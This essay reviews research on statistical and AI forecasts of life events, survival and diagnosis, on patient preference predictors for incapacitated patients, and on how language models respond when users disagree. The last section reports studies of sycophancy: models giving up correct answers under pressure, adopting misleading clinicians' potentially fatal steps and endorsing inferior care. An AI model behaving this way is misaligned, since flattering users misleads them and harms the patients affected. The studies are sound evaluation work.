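Language models predict better after training on the outcome in question. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) further trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey. Each history lists events such as finishing school, marrying, changing jobs and falling ill, with the person's age at the time. The researchers cut the histories off at random points and had the model predict what happened next.

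The model predicted the right kind of event 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3 percent of the time, versus 15.0 percent for XGBoost. Most of its advantage therefore came from predicting when events would happen. Some events are easy to predict. For people who start military service, for example, the next event is almost always finishing it. All the methods did worse for people in their twenties, when many kinds of events happen close together.

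LifeSentence reads text, but it is a statistical rule in Meehl's sense because Liu and colleagues fitted it to past outcomes. Such training may not help with unfamiliar questions. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on answers from 170 social science studies. The model explained 7.6 percent of the differences between people in those studies but only 0.7 percent in 40 new ones. Most questions that users bring to a general assistant are probably more like the new studies, because nobody has trained the assistant on records of how the choices they ask about turned out.

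General-purpose AI models can come close to the average error of models fitted to data for a specific task. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates of cancer survival with those of a random survival forest, a method they had fitted to earlier patients. For prostate cancer patients in one of their two datasets, GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 5.5 years on average and the forest by 6.6 years, although the margins of error overlap. For lung cancer patients in the same dataset, the forest was slightly better, with an average error of 2.2 years against 2.4. These errors are partly estimates, because many patients were still alive when the records ended.

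The fitted method ranked patients better than GPT-5.6 Sol for every type of cancer in both datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.82 for the prostate patients and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.75. GPT-5.6 Sol seems able to estimate roughly how long patients with a given disease live, but less able to predict which of them will live longer, and an individual patient's prognosis requires both.

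The most impressive result for AI is in diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compared a system called MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on the same simulated cases, which both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

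The comparison was difficult for the physicians. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, specialists or teams usually handle such hard cases, but the study included neither. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish whether patients would end up healthier. Even so, the gap of 47 percentage points is far larger than any in the older reviews of experts and rules.

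The hard cases also involved unusual patients, for whom a forecast of the typical answer fails. The system may have done so well with them because it could ask for the facts that made a patient unusual, and because each patient already had a disease that the right questions and tests could reveal. An assistant can also ask questions when someone wants to know whether they will be happy in a new career, but part of the answer depends on things that haven't happened yet.

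### When the data set the limit

One way to find out whether a better model would improve a poor forecast is to try many methods on the same data. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes at age 15, such as school suspensions, health and family income. The data came from a study that followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, and their families, through surveys, tests and home visits. The models used more than 15,000 pieces of information collected up to age 9.

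Compared with predicting the average for everyone, the best procedure reduced squared error by only 3 percent for the median outcome. For 31 percent of the outcomes, it did no better than the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with reductions of 62 percent for the child's height and 53 percent for household income.

The complicated methods added very little. Cantrell and colleagues compared the best procedure for each outcome with a formula that used a single fact, and the median gain was one percentage point. Even for the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median gain was six points. This fits what Dawes found about simple formulas and suggests that choosing a different standard method would not have helped much.

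These lives may still have been predictable, despite the low scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, examined an earlier contest that used the same survey and also ended in low scores. They argue that low scores are evidence of unpredictability only if researchers can rule out other explanations, such as a small sample or important facts that nobody recorded. Cantrell and colleagues can't rule these out. They had 2,121 families and did not test language models or other new methods. They also forecast six years ahead, which leaves plenty of time for accidents, illnesses and lucky breaks.

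Missing facts can matter more than sample size. Cantrell and colleagues describe a project to predict who would have or adopt a child. Forecasts from a small survey beat forecasts from a large population register, mainly because the survey had asked people about their plans, which were otherwise private.

### What an average says about unusual people

An AI's good average record is a reason to trust its forecast about a person when nothing else is known about the case. It is a much weaker reason when the person differs from most people with the same recorded facts, because accurate forecasts for typical people can produce a good average even when forecasts for the others are badly wrong, as the example of Eva shows.

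Users who object to an assistant's advice are not a random sample of its users. Suppose the advice is right for 90 out of 100 users and wrong for the other 10 because of circumstances the assistant doesn't know about. If 6 of those 10 object, and 9 of the 90 object mistakenly, then 15 people object and 6 of them are right. The advice is right for 60 percent of the people who object and for about 95 percent of those who don't. When a user objects, the assistant is still more likely to be right than the user, but by a much smaller margin than its average accuracy suggests.

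If the 90 objected as readily as the 10, however, 54 of them would object mistakenly, and only 6 of the 60 objectors would be right. The advice would be right for 90 percent of the objectors, the same as for everyone else, so the assistant would learn nothing from an objection. Because the assistant's average accuracy is 90 percent in both cases, nobody can tell from that figure which case applies.

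## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

Hospitals have to weigh forecasts against personal knowledge whenever a patient is too ill to decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which 47 percent of patients aged 65 and over needed someone else to take part in their decisions two days after entering the hospital. That person is usually a relative. If the patient's wishes are unknown, the relative is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a principle called substituted judgment. This requires predicting the patient's wish, which may differ from what would be best for the patient. Some bioethicists think a statistical rule or a language model could help relatives make that prediction.

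### How often relatives are right

Relatives predict the patient's choice correctly about 68 percent of the time, according to *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 studies that covered 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives and 19,526 pairs of answers. An unconscious patient cannot confirm a prediction, so the studies used hypothetical choices. People who could still speak said whether they would want a treatment if they lost the ability to decide, and their relatives separately predicted their answers. In one scenario, a patient has been in a coma and on a breathing machine for months after a stroke, and recovery is unlikely. The question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if the heart stops.

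Relatives the patient had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would appoint. Relatives who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate either, although individual studies differ. The review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with 29 percent higher accuracy. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that physicians were even less accurate than relatives. It adds that relatives may be less accurate in a real emergency, when they are grieving and have to make sense of medical facts.

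A figure like 68 percent should also be compared with a base rate. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, which covered 200 pairs, gives enough detail to calculate one. The table compares the relatives with someone who always predicts the most common answer.

| Choice after a stroke | Relatives correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
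| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a randomized trial or taking the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

The relatives did slightly worse each time. They were only slightly able to tell which patients would differ from the majority. In the third scenario, they predicted that 21 percent of the patients who wanted to join the trial would join, and 11 percent of those who didn't.

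### From opinion polls to a patient's own messages

Shalowitz and colleagues built a simple rule from American opinion surveys. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and refuse it otherwise. The rule uses no facts about the patient except the prognosis. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and relatives 78.4 percent. Both figures are above 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier. The researchers had to decide whether vaguely worded scenarios counted as hopeful or hopeless, so the test was not entirely mechanical. Still, knowing the patient apparently did not make relatives more accurate than a rule based on national surveys.

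In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then compare an incapacitated patient with these people and estimate the probability that the patient would want a given treatment.

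The bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They would fine-tune a language model, which means training it further, on a smaller set of text by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts and records of earlier treatment decisions. Someone would then describe the medical situation to the model, and it would predict what the patient would choose.

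The first predictor can be a statistical rule in Meehl's sense. The second is harder to classify, because its developers fit it to what the patient wrote, and most patients have written little or nothing about ventilators.

### The tests so far

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) was the first machine-learning test of Rid and Wendler's idea. It tried several methods on Swiss survey answers from 1,811 people. The best accuracy was 70.6 percent, according to Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, who call the tool similar to their own proposal. But the tool learned from a population survey, so its accuracy is better evidence for the group version than for a model trained on one person's writings.

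Whether 70.6 percent accuracy is good depends on how much people's wishes differ. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 people aged 50 and over from the Swiss part of the same survey. About 63 percent wanted doctors to try to revive them if their heart or breathing stopped, and 59 percent would accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable suffering. About 95 percent would refuse life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain the ability to decide. A predictor with 70.6 percent accuracy would be useful for the first two questions, but for the third it would do much worse than predicting that everyone would refuse.

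Language models have reached similar scores using a person's own choices. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 used some of a patient's choices between treatments to predict the rest with about 70 percent accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five sample choices to 64 percent with ten, then leveled off. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may learn more from the same choices.

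The highest score comes from the smallest test, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 people trained an AI agent to speak for them. The agent's choices matched theirs 86.7 percent of the time. According to Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, the participants first told the agent what mattered to them, including what they would give up for more time. For each of five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to terminal illness, they then committed to their own choice before seeing the agent's. This makes at most 75 choices, and choices by the same person are likely to resemble one another, so the true rate could easily be quite different.

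These participants had also told the agent directly what they valued, so the study didn't test whether a model can work out someone's wishes from old emails. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page about a Singapore project to build the personalized tool, cites the 86.7 percent as an early result. The project now plans to learn people's priorities by taking them through scenarios, which seems sensible given how much more a person's own answers revealed in the survey research described earlier. But people must take part before they fall ill, and many who would do so might also fill in an advance directive, a document that records their wishes.

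No test can settle what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Earp and colleagues point out that even patients who recover may answer differently than they would have before the illness. They suggest testing relatives and predictors on the same hypothetical choices and, where possible, studying people shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover.

### Do group data ignore the patient's reasons?

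Critics of Rid and Wendler's predictor object that it uses the wrong kind of evidence, even if it is accurate. Suppose it predicts that a retired teacher would refuse a ventilator, on the grounds that most people of her age, education and religion would. The prediction would be the same whatever her own reasons were, and even if she had none. The critics hold that doctors respect her only if they act on values she held herself.

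The personalized predictor is one reply to this objection. Another is that patients may care more about getting the treatment they want than about how it was chosen. Howard and colleagues report that most patients in an earlier survey supported using a predictor if it made relatives' predictions more accurate. Most patients also preferred a more accurate method to one that was easier on their families. If a patient would have wanted doctors to use group data to predict her wishes, refusing to use the data doesn't seem to respect her. This reply doesn't cover patients who would have objected, and a hospital would need some way for them to say so in advance.

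Accurate predictions can also repeat an injustice. Howard and colleagues note that some African American patients prefer aggressive treatment at the end of life partly because they don't trust medical staff to do everything possible for them. A predictor would treat that preference the same as one that had nothing to do with distrust.

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (2026) that predictors could be useful even if the objection is right. Doctors often have to decide what is in a patient's best interests, and a forecast of what similar people want might make those decisions faster and more consistent.

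### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalized predictor fails no matter what the patient has written. The paper's example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralyzed if she survived.

Suppose that a month before Alice lost the ability to speak, she wrote to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralyzed and attached to a machine. A model trained on her messages may predict that she would refuse life support, but it is unnecessary because her family could read the message itself. They would also see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, while training can discard all of this context. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model would still produce an answer, but from patterns in other people's text. That answer would have the same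 fault that critics found in group data, and it would be more misleading because it is presented as personal.

Most people leave mixed evidence of their wishes. Alice may have written for years that withdrawing life support is a sin, as her church teaches, but recently told a friend that she had begun to doubt it. Marchegiani expects the model to repeat the older view because it appears more often.

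Marchegiani's alternative is a search tool that finds relevant statements, quotes them word for word with dates and sources, and sorts them into those for and against treatment. Relatives and doctors would decide what the statements mean. The tool would intrude more on privacy, since a search for Alice's views on ventilators might show messages about an affair to her family.

The first half of the dilemma is convincing, because people should read a clear and recent statement when there is one. The second half works only if evidence from other people is worthless or improper, and the search tool relies on such evidence too. Marchegiani's examples of statements it might return include one in which Alice says her faith is a big part of who she is, and Marchegiani counts it in favor of treatment. But nobody can tell how strongly it favors treatment without knowing what religious people tend to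 choose. Relatives must still supply that knowledge and weigh a dozen such hints in their heads, and formulas usually do this kind of weighing better than experts.

Earp and colleagues reply to doubts about accuracy by citing a study in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes with about 85 percent accuracy. Marchegiani answers that this model could draw on the interview text when it answered, while the proposed tool would only have been trained on the patient's text. This objection is fair, but it counts against fine-tuning, not against prediction itself. A hospital could have a model read the patient's statements found by a search and give a probability alongside the quotations. Relatives could then check the evidence and still get help combining it.

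### When a confident relative disagrees

Howard and colleagues suggest using a predictor as a "soft" default. The doctor would tell the relative the prediction and propose to treat the patient accordingly unless the relative objects. Unsure relatives could accept the proposal, which might spare them some distress, and those who were confident of the patient's wishes could overrule it. This policy builds in Meehl's exception for special cases, using the relative's confidence as the sign that a case is special.

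Relatives would probably welcome this arrangement. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else, and 21 supported the idea of a predictor. But 24 said that the relative should decide whether and how to use it, and five thought they didn't need one because they knew what the patient wanted.

Always letting confident relatives overrule the predictor works better than simply following it only if those relatives are more accurate than the predictor *for the same patients*. Suppose 40 of 100 relatives are confident and 34 of those 40 are right, or 85 percent, while the predictor is right for 70 of all 100 patients. Relatives may feel confident mostly in easy cases, such as a coma with no hope of recovery, where the predictor is also more accurate. If it is right for 36 of those 40 patients, letting the relatives overrule it gives two more patients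 the wrong treatment.

Meier and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether confidence is related to accuracy. They asked people how well they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment, and compared their answers to the three treatment questions with the partner's own. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the study's averages.

| How well people thought they knew | Share of people | Treatment questions right |
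|---|---|---|
| Very well | 36% | about 68% |
| Rather well | 46% | about 65% |
| Not very well or not at all | 18% | about 51% |

People's confidence predicted their accuracy to some extent. Those who admitted they were unsure scored lower than everyone else, but the very confident were hardly more accurate than the fairly confident. Part of the gap between the unsure and the rest may come from the scoring, because people could answer "I have no idea" and apparently got no point for it. Those who felt unsure probably chose this answer more often, which could lower their scores even if their guesses were no worse.

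Someone who always gave the most common answer would have been right on about 72 percent of these questions, slightly more often than even the very confident partners. Meier and colleagues did not run a predictor on the same couples, so we can't tell whether the predictor or the partner would have been right when they disagreed. If knowing a partner's wishes "rather well" counted as confidence, 82 percent of people could overrule the predictor, so the default would matter only for the rest.

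Other evidence gives less reason to trust relatives' confidence. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African American dialysis patients in which only 35 percent of relatives agreed with the patient about the goals of care at the end of life. Agreement was only weakly related to relatives' confidence about making decisions. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people drew confidence from earlier talks with their partner but couldn't entirely set aside their own wishes. The 2006 review found that such talks did not improve accuracy. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that relatives' own values also seem to affect which treatment they recommend for patients with dementia.

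A hospital could ask relatives for specific facts about the patient, not just their sense of what the patient would want. Howard and colleagues mention Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions in all circumstances. If a daughter says that her father is one of them, doctors can check this, and it should outweigh a forecast that left it out. They have much less evidence if she says only that she knows him. But requiring a reason would discount some relatives who know a patient well and can't explain how. To find out how often such relatives are right, researchers would have to record each relative's prediction, confidence and reasons along with the predictor's forecast, and compare them all with the patient's own answer.

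## How language models react when a user disagrees

When a user types an objection to a chatbot's advice, whether the advice changes depends mostly on how developers trained and instructed the model. A hospital, by contrast, can set a rule for what happens when a relative disagrees with a forecast.

When a user disagrees, a model can err by giving in to an uninformative objection, such as "are you sure?" from a user who knows no more about the matter than the model does. Researchers call this error sycophancy. The model can also err by rejecting an informative objection and so missing a fact that should have changed its advice. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), most studies measure how often models drop correct answers under pressure but rarely report how often the same pressure leads them to correct wrong ones.

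### Why one rate of giving way is not enough

Suppose model A changes its judgment after 80 percent of informative objections and 75 percent of uninformative ones, while model B does so after 60 percent and 10 percent. Counting only accepted corrections would favor A, even though A changes its judgment almost as often when the objection is uninformative. If the two kinds of objection were equally common, 52 percent of A's changes would follow an informative objection, compared with 86 percent of B's.

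Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate a model's skill from its general readiness to concede. Let H be the share of good objections it accepts and F the share of bad ones. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity is zero for a model that treats good and bad objections alike. Bias is negative for a model that concedes easily and positive for one that rarely concedes.

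Whether challenges improve a model's answers also depends on how often it was right to begin with. Let a be the share of its initial answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers it corrects when challenged, and g the share of right answers it gives up when challenged. If a user challenges every answer, accuracy changes by (1 − a)r − ag, so it rises only when a is below r/(r + g). *Room to Reconsider* gives the same threshold. The table applies these formulas to A and B, treating challenges to wrong answers as informative and challenges to right answers as uninformative.

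| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.17 | 1.53 |
| Bias (c) | −0.76 | 0.51 |
| Challenges help if initial accuracy is below | 52% | 86% |
| Accuracy after challenges, if 70% before | 41.5% | 81% |

Real users don't challenge every answer. If they object mostly when the model is wrong, even A could improve.

Sorting objections by whether the user was right is also only an approximation. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that researchers should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless claim can be true.

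### Objections without a reason

Basta and colleagues tested seven models on exam questions in subjects such as law, health and mathematics. For each model, they picked questions it consistently got right and others it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer to the first kind and the right answer to the second, using the same wording for both. The user might claim expertise or repeat the demand, but never gave an argument.

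GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro gave up correct answers in at most 25 percent of these conversations, and their sensitivity was between 1.5 and 1.8. Three Ministral models gave up correct answers in 53 to 81 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 55 to 97 percent, depending on the kind of pressure, with sensitivities below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B conceded almost every time, whether or not the user was right. All the models except the GPT-6 pair also accepted at least 79 percent of the correct answers that users proposed, so they would have looked excellent in a study that measured only that.

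Since the user offered no argument, the GPT-6 models probably told the cases apart by checking the proposed answer against the question. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) found that models accept wrong answers more often when the answers are harder to check. They gave eight models logic puzzles, such as working out which pet the Dane owns, and had a user insist on a wrong answer. Models adopted that answer in 6.4 percent of conversations when a single clue was enough to rule it out, and in 29.7 percent when refuting it took between 4 and 16 clues. On these harder puzzles, models gave way in 35.5 percent of conversations about the ones they couldn't solve and 3.5 percent about the ones they could.

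The user was always wrong in this test, so deferring to them was always a mistake. In general, though, deferring to a confident person may be reasonable when one can't solve the puzzle oneself.

Models handled disagreement better when given more room to reason, in both studies that varied it. Yang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning, and the rates at which they adopted wrong answers on the harder puzzles fell from 19.2 and 12.5 percent, respectively, to zero. In *Room to Reconsider*, challenges left the accuracy of three Qwen setups unchanged or slightly lower when replies were limited to 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same challenges raised accuracy by 3.8 to 5.7 percentage points.

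Forceful language made little difference to how often models conceded. Basta and colleagues found that only one of the models they tested, a Ministral model, conceded clearly more often as the wording got stronger. The two GPT-6 models conceded less often. Yang and colleagues found that logical fallacies and emotional appeals worked slightly less well than plain repetition.

These results cover questions whose answers a model can check for itself. If a user says that office work makes them miserable, the model can't determine whether that is true by thinking for longer.

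### Whether the reason is any good

Giving a reason for an objection often makes a model more willing to concede without helping it tell good objections from bad ones. In one condition of the study by Basta and colleagues, the user named a textbook without reporting what it said. The book was a standard work when the user was right and an invented one when the user was wrong, so a model that recognized the real books had an extra clue. Yet citations made five of the seven models more likely to concede. They also made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The older study *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) likewise found that models accept objections more often when the user includes reasoning, even flawed reasoning.

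Models also do not always take relevance into account as they should. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models new facts, some relevant to the question and some not. Only GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B reacted more strongly to the relevant facts in every condition, and GPT-5.1's confidence moved only about 1.3 times as much for relevant facts as for irrelevant ones. Most of the models, however, rarely changed their answers because of an irrelevant fact.

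Models respond to how reliable a source appears. Shapira and colleagues attached the same wrong answer to different sources and found that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed an apparent expert or reference work much more often than the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its reply made little difference to how often it followed the user. Some of what looks like flattery may therefore come from giving too much weight to any claim in the conversation.

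Making a model less sycophantic could also make it less likely to accept reliable information. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted answers from the user and from a trustworthy source, using a mixture of right and wrong suggestions. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of the user's answers and 27 percent of the source's. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 percent. Opus 5 would look far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rejected most of the trustworthy source's answers. Instructions against sycophancy lowered adoption rates for both the user and the source.

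Basta and colleagues found the same problem when they told models to change an answer only because of an argument or fact that held up when rechecked. When the user claimed authority, the instruction cut Llama's concessions to wrong users from 97 to 11 percent, but it also cut Llama's acceptance of correct answers from 99 to 38 percent. With the instruction, GPT-6 Luna conceded less often to both right and wrong users but got no better at telling them apart.

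A model can resist pressure and still accept corrections. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of questions about images, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the least likely to abandon a correct answer but also the least likely to accept a correction. Grok 4.6 resisted false claims about as well and accepted considerably more corrections. Training can target these two errors separately. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin (2026) rewarded models both for ignoring pressure and for responding to evidence, and reports that all five models tested improved on every measure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly distinguishes messages that only assert disagreement from messages that supply new information, such as a reference note.

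Models did much better when they had a trustworthy fact to consult. Basta and colleagues also had them act as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never made the change without confirmation, however hard the user pressed, and they carried out at least 98 percent of legitimate requests. One of the five was Llama, which had given up nearly all its correct answers on the exam questions. A model giving advice on careers or family life has no such system message to check whether the user is right.

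### Doctors who argue with a model

In medicine, a user who disagrees can give both a conclusion and detailed reasons. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case description alone. It then saw the same description with a clinician's list of diagnoses and suggested next steps, and was told to do its own analysis. The clinician's list was either an expert one that included the right diagnosis or a misleading one that left it out.

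The share of model lists that included the right diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points with the expert's input and fell by 5.4 points with the misleading input. Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting gained 9.2 points with the expert's input and lost almost nothing with the misleading input, which lowered GPT-4o's share by 29.8 points.

Some of the gain comes from copying, because a model could include the right diagnosis by repeating the expert's list. Models also ranked the right diagnosis first more often, which requires choosing it from the list, but that doesn't show that they reasoned better about the patient. The average loss from the misleading list was smaller, but that doesn't prove good judgment either. The misleading list did not argue against the right diagnosis, so a model could copy from it and keep its own correct answer.

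The researchers then had clinicians argue with the model over several turns. The clinician gave reasons for the right diagnosis if the model had picked a wrong one, and for a plausible alternative if the model had picked the right one. The table shows how often selected models switched.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
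| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The first two models accept almost any objection from a user, while the last resists almost all of them. Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. Its sensitivity, as Basta and colleagues measure it, was about 1.2 without reasoning and 0.9 with it, so reasoning seems to have made it resist objections more without making it better at telling which ones are right. The choice of cases may explain part of this, because GPT-5 gets more diagnoses right when it reasons, and its remaining errors may be harder to correct. Yang and colleagues couldn't have detected this resistance to correction, because the user was never right in their puzzles.

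When a clinician gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis, the effect differed in direction between models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis 45.7 percent of the time when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one, and 16.5 percent when the clinician only asserted it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 42.9 percent with reasons and 73.9 percent without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an explicit argument more critically but treat a bare assertion as a doctor's authoritative judgment. The plausibility of the wrong diagnosis had a more consistent effect. In 20 of the 21 settings, the model yielded more often to a plausible wrong diagnosis than to a poor one.

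A statement of doubt from the clinician made models less vulnerable to bad input. Lopez and colleagues tested three models after adding a line beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's message. Misleading input had lowered the rate at which GPT-5 included the right diagnosis from 75.5 to 65.1 percent, and the added line closed this gap. It also reversed the smaller losses of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Expert input still helped when it included the same line.

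That is more useful than an instruction that makes a model resist everyone, but keeping the expert's answer somewhere on a list is a fairly easy test. When the researchers counted only the top diagnosis, the line clearly helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 against misleading input but did little for the other two models. The line also doesn't help users who are confidently wrong, because they have no reason to add it.

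The misleading clinician also recommended some next steps that medical raters thought could lead to a death. Over 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of these steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11 percent. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of a model's runs cut the average across all models from 32 to 5 percent and preserved about 73 percent of the expert's helpful steps. A hospital could therefore remove many of the errors a model copies from a clinician by asking it the same question repeatedly and filtering the answers this way, although GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 still repeated about 30 percent of the potentially fatal steps.

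### When the user states a preference

People also disagree with advice because they want something different. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) found that GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 can acknowledge such a preference without acting on it much. The study added statements to a patient's case, for example that the patient valued quality of life more than a longer life. Each model recommended a treatment and rated its recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

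The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but on average their ratings moved by only 13% to 27% of the possible range, or roughly half a point to one point. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while Claude's and Gemini's averaged 2.0. If the ratings are comparable, the choice of model could affect the treatment more than the patient's stated values do.

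It's hard to say how far the ratings should have moved. Some statements, such as a wish to make one's own decisions, don't clearly call for more or less aggressive treatment, and these moved the ratings least. The study also used only two cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology, and no doctor checked whether the models' self-ratings matched their recommendations. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model that acknowledges a preference has taken it into account. Having GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before it reasoned did not make its recommendations more responsive to them.

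Persistent users have more effect. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) built 450 cases from clinical guidance in which someone asks for advice about a child, an elderly parent or an animal. A simulated caregiver either asked neutral follow-up questions or pressed for an inferior option for up to five turns. The table shows how often the model's advice became inappropriate in cases where its first neutral answer was appropriate.

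| Model | Neutral follow-up | Caregiver wants the inferior option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7 percent of its first replies to these caregivers, and the total reached 42 percent after one more turn. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed most of the inappropriate advice.

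The sizes of these effects are uncertain because another language model, GPT-6 Luna, graded the advice. By its grades, the caregiver's preference raised the failure rate by 46.7 points on a matched set of conversations. Two medical trainees who reviewed the same conversations found increases of 20.0 and 16.7 points. The effect seems real, but the table may overstate it considerably.

When the caregiver also stressed practical difficulties, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 33.9 to 65.2 percent. Some of that shift could be sensible in a real conversation. A daughter who says she can't lift her father is reporting a limit on what care is possible, and a model that ignored it would be making the second error. But the model could arrange help with lifting instead of endorsing worse care.

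Whose preference it was also made little difference to the models' advice. Mishra and colleagues compared requests for the same inferior option from an elderly patient and from an adult child, in cases where the patient could plausibly have asked for advice personally. Relative to neutral conversations, the patient's request raised inappropriate advice by 35.4 points and the child's by 33.4 points, a difference well within the margin of error. The right treatment may be the same in both conversations, but only the patient's wish is direct evidence of what the patient wants. In the caregiver conversations, models asked about the patient's own wishes, or advised checking them, in fewer than one in five of the replies the researchers examined.

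Models agree even more on other personal choices. Yang and colleagues asked models about choices from a set of mental-health questions, then had the user push for one option. By the last turn, the models endorsed that option in 77 percent of conversations, compared with 13 percent for one side of a contested policy. Because these choices had no correct answer, the figure measures how readily models agree, not how often they are wrong to agree.

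### Whether models know what they don't know

A model that recognized the gaps in its knowledge could ask a question when it lacked a fact and keep its judgment when it had the facts it needed. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, provides one measure of this ability. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent.

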